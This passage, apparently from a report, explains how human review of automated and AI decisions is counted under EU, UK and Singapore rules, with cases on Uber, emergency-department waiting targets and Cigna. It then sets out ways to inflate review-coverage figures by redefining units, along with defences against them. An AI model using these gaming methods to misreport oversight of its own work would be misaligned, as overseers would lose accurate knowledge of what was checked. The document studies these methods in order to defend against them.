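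The appeal court looked at each driver separately. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, Uber had not shown how its staff influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted them or heard their side. The court therefore held that software alone had decided those cases. Uber had interviewed the remaining driver in person before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. The court described the reviews it rejected as not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

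Uber said two people had reviewed all four cases, or 100%. The court accepted that there had been human review in one case, or 25%. The second reviewer made no difference, because the court wanted to know what the reviewers had done.

The court also had no examples or concrete numbers of drivers whom the risk team had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*. A company could record such contacts and how often its reviewers overrule the software. Suppose 2% of fraud alerts are wrong and a careful reviewer would notice each one. Among 100 alerts, there is a 13% chance that none is wrong (0.98^100), so a record with no overrulings is weak evidence that the review was symbolic. Among 1,000 alerts, about 20 would be wrong on average, and the chance of none is practically zero. If the reviewers had still overruled nothing, either the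 software was much more accurate than assumed or the review was symbolic.

The person affected can also lose some rights when a human makes the decision. In a note on the Uber rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to decisions made solely by software. The driver whose request for information failed was the one who had been given an interview. Metikoš points out that a person may formally decide while an algorithm plays a crucial part, and prefers the wider reading of the Austrian regulator, which granted such a request in 2020. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed this gap, because an algorithm's output can now count as the decision even if a person signs afterwards.

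In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions to deactivate drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, lists these as temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in any of them. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human review, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

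Nobody has published the number of decisions behind the fine. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that, according to Uber, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason, while the fine covers incidents from 2020 to 2022 and includes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber also says that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. That statement doesn't cover temporary suspensions, which also stop drivers from earning money on the platform.

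The unit could be much smaller. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a document published by the Dutch courts (Rechtspraak), a foundation claims that Uber makes a prohibited automated decision each time it sets a driver's fare or allocates a ride. A driver who completes 40 rides a week for 48 weeks would then be subject to at least 3,840 decisions a year, two for each ride. However carefully Uber's staff reviewed deactivations, people would have taken part in almost none of its decisions. This is a claimant's argument, not a ruling, and a court might find that a single fare doesn't affect a driver significantly. But the related rulings of April 2023 lend it some support. The appeal court largely granted drivers' requests for information about the systems that match passengers and set prices. Since the court read the right to such information narrowly, it must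 have regarded matching and pricing as automated decisions.

### Published text that needs no label

The EU's AI Act uses a different unit, the published text. Under Article 50(4), whoever uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that no label is needed if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody has assumed editorial responsibility. Both conditions must hold, so a text that an editor has read still needs a label if nobody takes responsibility for publishing it.

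The wording doesn't specify how much of the text the reviewer must read. "Editorial control" might describe an editor who chooses the subject, writes the instructions for the AI and decides where the article appears, but doesn't read it. The party with editorial responsibility can be a company, so the exemption doesn't require naming an individual.

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on these duties. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) still gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which they apply. At the time, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, were assessing whether the code is adequate. If they find it adequate, signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act.

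According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), signatories who publish text commit to establishing or maintaining appropriate policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring that a person or company holds editorial responsibility. Media companies may apply their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. These commitments concern having a procedure, so a newspaper could have an excellent policy and still be unable to say which of last month's articles an editor had read, unless its own system recorded that.

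Readers can't work out review coverage from the labels. Suppose a website publishes 1,000 AI-written texts in a month, 600 of them on matters of public interest. Editors review 450 of those 600 and none of the others, and the publisher takes responsibility for everything. Only the 150 unreviewed texts on matters of public interest need a label, because the duty doesn't cover the other 400, whether or not anyone has read them. A reader who assumed that people had reviewed every unlabelled text would put coverage at 85%, but editors reviewed 75% of the texts that the duty covers and 45% of all texts.

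### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* classes a decision as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rules apply to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A parallel test for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under that test, a legal effect must be adverse, so a police count of significant decisions would leave out some that a bank's count would include.

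The words "in the taking of the decision" distinguish human involvement in making a decision from human review afterwards, which organisations tend to add together. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, describes two roles for human review. It can determine whether a decision was solely automated, and it can be a duty under data protection law, as when somebody contests an automated decision and has the right to human intervention. Suppose a council's software decides 1,000 housing applications, 50 applicants object, and an officer reconsiders all 50 cases. The council has reviewed 100% of objections and 5% of decisions, but all 1,000 decisions were solely automated because no person was involved in taking any of them.

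The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, is responsible for explaining what makes involvement "meaningful". Its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), has been out for consultation since 31 March. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports the ICO's position that reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. It also reports that, in the ICO's view, designing or building the system does not by itself count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before any real decisions are made and so can't directly influence a particular outcome.

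Under the second position, human involvement has to concern the individual decision. A bank whose experts spent a year testing a lending model couldn't claim on that basis that people were involved in all 200,000 decisions the model later made. This requirement is stricter than the EU's code for publishers, under which signatories commit to a policy.

Recruitment is a harder case because software often acts before a person sees anything. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls tools that screen CVs or rank candidates a textbook example of automated decision-making. If such a tool rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reviews the other 100, she has reviewed everyone on her list but only 10% of the applicants. The 900 rejections probably affect people significantly, and nobody took part in them. Ranking can have the same effect without rejecting anyone if the recruiter stops reading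 after the first 100 names.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow.

Being classed as automated also has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. British law permits automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards and follows certain restrictions, including one on special category data, such as health data. A British lender can therefore admit that people take part in none of its decisions and be within the law, whereas an EU lender would need one of the three exceptions. This should make British companies a little more honest in their figures, since they have less to lose by reporting low human involvement.

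### Single actions by financial agents in Singapore

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for AI agents called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that MAS developed it with financial institutions and technology companies. The framework is not binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes it as neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

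The unit is an action an agent proposes to take. Fintech News Singapore's examples include starting a payment, submitting a trading order and approving a credit application. Before the agent can go ahead, the institution's systems check the proposed action against the agent's authority. Some actions go to a person. According to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*, the framework covers when to activate human oversight and what to record for each decision.

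The framework is based on the premise that agents work too fast for people to intervene in practice, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. A low share of human review is therefore part of the design. If a bank's agents propose 100,000 actions in a month and staff decide all 2,000 that are escalated to them, people have reviewed 100% of escalated actions and 2% of all actions. Software has assessed all 100,000, but, as with the AI monitors described earlier, that figure doesn't measure human review.

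The 2% depends on where the bank sets the threshold for escalation, and the bank has a financial reason to raise it. In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB cites McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, and tokens 20% to 25%. If oversight costs rise in step with the number of escalations, halving the escalations would cut the variable costs by more than a third. Pan's employer has an interest in automation, but he sensibly proposes that banks collect evidence on where intervention catches material problems, where it changes the proposed action, and where it only adds delay.

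### Units, acts and records compared

| Regime | Unit | What a person must do | Who keeps the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | A decision with a significant effect on someone, which may be a score | Influence the outcome, with the authority and competence to change it | The organisation responsible for the data, including a credit agency |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | A published text on a matter of public interest | Review the text or exercise editorial control | The publisher |
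| UK data protection law | A decision with a significant effect on someone | Take a meaningful part in making it | The organisation responsible for the data |
| Singapore's SAFR (voluntary) | An action proposed by an agent | Decide the actions that the system escalates | The financial institution |

The evidence in the first and third rows follows from organisations' general duty to be able to demonstrate that they comply with data protection law, which the CJEU repeated in the SCHUFA case. This duty helps explain why Uber lost in the cases of three drivers. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases but could not show how the review had mattered. A useful record would state who reviewed the case, what information she had, whether she contacted the person affected, and whether she had overruled the software in similar cases.

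None of the four regimes requires a coverage rate. Singapore's framework is not binding, and the EU and UK rules apply to each decision or text separately. The American slide rule does set a rate, requiring a second person to review 10% of negative smears. The audit standards leave the sample size to the auditor's judgement.

Where the law sets no required rate of human review, a high percentage gives a company little protection. Suppose people take a meaningful part in 9,000 of a European lender's 10,000 loan decisions. Coverage is 90%, but the lender still needs a legal exception for each of the other 1,000. It can count them only if it records every decision, including those that no person saw. Of the four regimes, Singapore's voluntary one comes closest to recommending such a record.

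## Meeting a review target by changing the unit

A company may set a minimum rate of human review even if no law requires one. Suppose its AI agents write 1,000 ten-page documents a month and staff read 600 of them in full. Coverage is 60%, and management wants 90%. Staff could read another 300 documents a month, or the company could change what it counts and reach 90% with no extra reading.

### Six ways to get from 60% to 90%

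Staff read the same 6,000 pages in every row of this table.

| What the company changes | Documents counted as read | Documents in the total | Coverage by document | Coverage by page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Attaches 334 unread documents to documents that staff read | 600 | 666 | 90% | 60% |
| Splits each document that staff read into six | 3,600 | 4,000 | 90% | 60% |
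| Exempts 334 unread documents as low risk | 600 | 666 | 90% | 90% |
| Records 334 unread documents as human work | 600 | 666 | 90% | 90% |
| Counts a document only when someone sends it for review, and leaves 334 waiting | 600 | 666 | 90% | 90% |
| Lets a reviewer sign 300 unread documents at once | 900 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

Attaching works under the any-part rule, because a combined document counts as read if somebody read half of it. Splitting raises the figure because the documents that staff read become 3,600 small ones, while the 400 they don't read stay whole. The company could also split easy pieces off the unread documents. If the agents took eight one-sentence notices out of each of the 400 and delivered them separately, staff could read all 3,200 in about nine hours, at ten seconds each. Coverage would be 3,800 ÷ 4,200, or 90%, and the 400 documents would still be unread.

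Exempting documents, recording them as human work (which can happen through small edits, as described earlier) and leaving them in a queue all take unread documents out of the total. To reach a target *t*, the company needs

documents to remove = extra documents it would otherwise have to read ÷ t

Here that is 300 ÷ 0.9, or 334 after rounding up. Removing a document from the total therefore raises coverage almost as much as reading one, and it takes no time. The queue also grows by 334 documents a month. After a year it would hold about 4,000 unread documents that were never included in a coverage figure, although staff might already be using them.

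All six changes can have honest reasons. For example, exempting routine letters leaves reviewers more time for contracts, and short documents are easier to check than long ones. But a rise of 30 percentage points with no extra reading would mislead anyone who took it to mean more review.

### Contracts just below a threshold

Public bodies must often hold an open competition for contracts above a certain value. The contract is the unit, and officials have some control over its value. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose potential contractors in advance for contracts below new thresholds. Contracts then bunched just below the thresholds, clearly in construction and services and less so in goods. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, compares the distribution of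 contract values before and after the reform to separate the effect of the thresholds from existing habits, such as a preference for round numbers.

Suppose that, before such a reform, a region signed 100 contracts a year worth slightly less than the new threshold and 100 worth slightly more. If the values stayed the same, 100 contracts would need an open competition after the reform. If officials bring 60 of those below the threshold, only 40 will need one. The region can still report that it held an open competition for 100% of contracts above the threshold. The bunching does not show how officials lowered the values, which they may have done by dividing purchases, leaving items out or making low estimates.

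Avoiding a control does not always make the result worse. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation below thresholds in Italian public works by administrations led by appointed, but not elected, officials. The manipulation reduced the number of bidders, but it had mixed effects on rebates (bidders' discounts) and positive effects on other outcomes. A control whose burden outweighs its benefits should probably have a higher threshold, but a government can raise the threshold openly and count the contracts it exempts.

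### When the clock starts in an emergency department

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. As hospitals worked towards this target, the reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010.

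Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, argue that nobody knows how much of the improvement in the health service's reported figures was genuine. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which delayed the start of the clock. Another target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours, so staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

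Denominators also varied. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but the share of emergency calls they logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

Bevan and Hood took these cases from inquiries, inspections and surveys. They stress that nobody had systematically audited the data, so they can't say how common gaming was. Officially, hospitals dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004/05, but in an independent survey only 77% of patients reported being dealt with that quickly. Patients may misremember times, but their errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to explain the whole 19-point gap.

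Kelman and Friedman (2009) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*. Using data for 2003 to 2006 from all 155 hospital trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals, they found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence that hospitals had gamed the target or neglected work it did not measure. Both accounts can be largely right if some hospitals gamed the target, but too few to affect the national results.

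A later study, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), found both distortion and benefit. It examined visits between 2011 and 2013, about 15 million according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018). A visit was 2.5 times as likely to end in the ten minutes before the limit as in any other ten-minute period. The target raised the probability of admission by 12%. The extra patients used few hospital resources after admission, so the researchers think many were admitted as placeholders to stop the clock. Yet affected patients waited 19 minutes less, and their death rate within 30 days was 14% lower, apparently because of the shorter waits and not the admissions. The study had no comparison hospitals without the target. Its estimates assume that hospitals did not choose which patients to hurry, and the researchers could test this only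 for recorded characteristics.

A review target could work the same way. Suppose the invented company responds by reading 100 more documents and exempting 223 others from review. It reports 700 ÷ 777, or 90%, while people have read 70% of all 1,000 documents. The share of documents read has risen by 10 points, instead of the reported 30.

Official definitions can also start measuring a wait late. England's monthly figures counted 12-hour waits from the moment doctors decided to admit a patient, not from the patient's arrival. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, or RCEM (2023), reported that 347,703 patients waited 12 hours or more in 2022 by the official measure, and 1,656,206 when counted from arrival, almost five times as many. In 2020/21, according to RCEM's letter to the statistics authority, the counts were 14,150 and 302,784, a 21-fold difference. Because the ratio changed so much,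 no fixed factor could convert one count into the other. The health service's standard contract for 2022/23 measures the 12-hour limit from arrival.

Adding easy cases can also improve a hospital's figure. Boyle notes in *What has the 4-hour access standard achieved?* that including minor injury units often has a disproportionate effect on a trust's performance. If a hospital deals with 80% of 10,000 patients within four hours and adds 10,000 patients from a minor injury unit that always meets the limit, its figure rises to 90%.

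Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, found a similar practice in a study of four hospitals that had to deal with 95% of emergency patients within six hours. At one hospital in 2012, 24% of recorded emergency stays lasted no more than 15 minutes. The researchers attribute these stays to patients referred by family doctors, whom the hospital moved straight to a short-stay unit but still counted as emergency patients. These patients hardly affected the hospital's reported figure, which was 97.8% at the end of that year and would have been about (97.8 − 24) ÷ 76, or 97.1%, without them. Easy units raise the figure most when performance on the rest is poor. If the hospital had dealt with only 80% of its other patients in time, the very short stays would have raised the figure to 85%.

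### One signature for many insurance denials

In many American states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the insurer Cigna handled some claims through a system called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared each test or treatment with a list of those that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former doctor described signing 50 at a time. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022.

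Signing 300,000 denials in batches of 50 would take 6,000 acts of signing. If the unit is the denial and a doctor's signature counts as review, each act adds 50 reviewed units and coverage is 100%. If a doctor must have opened the file, coverage is zero by the former employees' account.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Cigna (2023) described PXDX as a way to speed up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. It said in a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* that the review happens after treatment, so patients are not denied care, and that the process does not use AI or an algorithm. It told Healthcare Finance News that it automatically pays the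 vast majority of claims reviewed through PXDX, and that the claims it declines through PXDX are less than 1% of its total.

The denominator of that percentage includes the claims Cigna paid, which didn't need a doctor's review. If 300,000 denials were less than 1% of two months' claims, Cigna handled more than 30 million claims in that time. The share of *medical denials* that doctors signed in batches would show how far Cigna met the review requirement, and it could be much higher. The legal dispute is also about the unit. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes the question as whether an algorithm can provide the individual case review that California law requires, or only a person can.

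### Inflated figures for AI use

The documented cases of gaming in AI work involve how much people use AI, not how much they review. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their token counts and climb an internal leaderboard. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, reports that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce also used tokens wastefully to meet usage figures they treated as targets. According to Fortune (2026), Meta and Amazon soon scrapped the tracking, and an Amazon executive reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI."

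None of these cases involved a review target, but it seems reasonable to infer that companies would redefine units to meet one. Amazon had told its employees that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching it. Redefining a unit also costs less than burning tokens. However, any employee can inflate a token count, whereas managers usually define the unit of review and may want an accurate figure. Managers are not a reliable safeguard, though, since in New Zealand, Tenbensel and colleagues attributed the highest levels of gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to frontline staff.

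### Defences and how people can get around them

The simplest defence is to fix the unit, the denominator and the meaning of "read" before setting the target. This is easy at first, but the definition becomes outdated as the work changes. If the company needs a new unit, it can publish coverage under both definitions for several months, so that readers see 60% beside 90% for the same documents. Units can also change while their definition stays the same, as pull requests have by growing longer. Bevan and Hood object that announcing exactly how one will measure performance almost invites gaming. They suggest keeping some uncertainty in the monitoring, as with speed cameras, where drivers know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. A company could publish its definitions and keep secret which documents it will check.

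Publishing coverage in a fine unit alongside a coarse one exposes attaching and splitting, because page coverage stays at 60% in both cases. This takes little work if software already counts pages or lines, but much more if reviewers have to record which pages they read. Padding can raise the finer figure too. If agents add five pages of standard terms to each of the 600 documents that staff read, page coverage rises to 9,000 ÷ 13,000, or 69%, even if reviewers skip the familiar pages. The finer figure also does not reveal exempted and relabelled documents, because their pages are removed from the total too.

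To find missing documents, the company can compare its total with a count that the people responsible for the target don't control, like the bank's list of refunds in the online shop example. If its storage system lists 1,000 new files and the review report covers 666, somebody has to explain the other 334. Matching the records takes work, especially if some files were written without AI. The comparison can fail if both counts use units that staff can combine, because one bank transfer may pay 50 refunds. It also misses work that staff do in personal accounts.

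Tenbensel and colleagues say the lack of independent verification created the opportunity for gaming in New Zealand. They also describe tests that need only the hospital's own records. About 10% of stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes should have been exactly 360, the limit, but at one hospital the share peaked at 24%. The invented company could look for similar patterns, such as many documents just below the length at which review becomes compulsory, or many reviews that last exactly the minimum time. People who know about the tests can evade them by varying their entries.

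Readers can judge exemptions more easily if the company publishes both the rule and the number of documents in each exempt class. If they know that staff read 600 of the 666 documents subject to review and that another 334 were exempt, they can calculate that staff read 60% of the total. But publishing the rule also shows anyone who wants to avoid review which label to use. Staff can also apply a class too broadly, as the varying share of "life-threatening" ambulance calls suggests. If the exempt share grows from 5% to 33% in a few months, the company should read a random sample of exempt documents to check that they qualify.

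A random audit of documents recorded as read is the only one of these defences that directly exposes batch signatures. An auditor picks some of the documents and finds out whether the reviewer opened each file, how long she spent on it and what she remembers. If 900 documents are recorded as read and a reviewer signed 300 of these without opening them, a random sample of ten has a 98% chance of including at least one of the 300. If she signed only 45 that way, the chance is about 40%, and a sample of 60 raises it to about 95%. Auditing 60 documents at half an hour each takes 30 hours.

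Waiting for complaints is cheaper but much less effective. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, which would be about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials.

Reviewers can defeat an audit by opening every file and leaving it on the screen while they do something else. The company can counter this by planting errors, as described earlier, or by asking reviewers what the documents contained. Audits should also be unannounced. English hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their waiting times, so the figures didn't reflect an ordinary week.

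Bevan and Hood report that spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting in three. They also describe how Soviet supervisors tolerated or encouraged gaming by factories because their own success depended on the same figures. A manager who has promised the board 90% review coverage has a similar incentive, so the internal auditor should report to someone who isn't judged on that figure.
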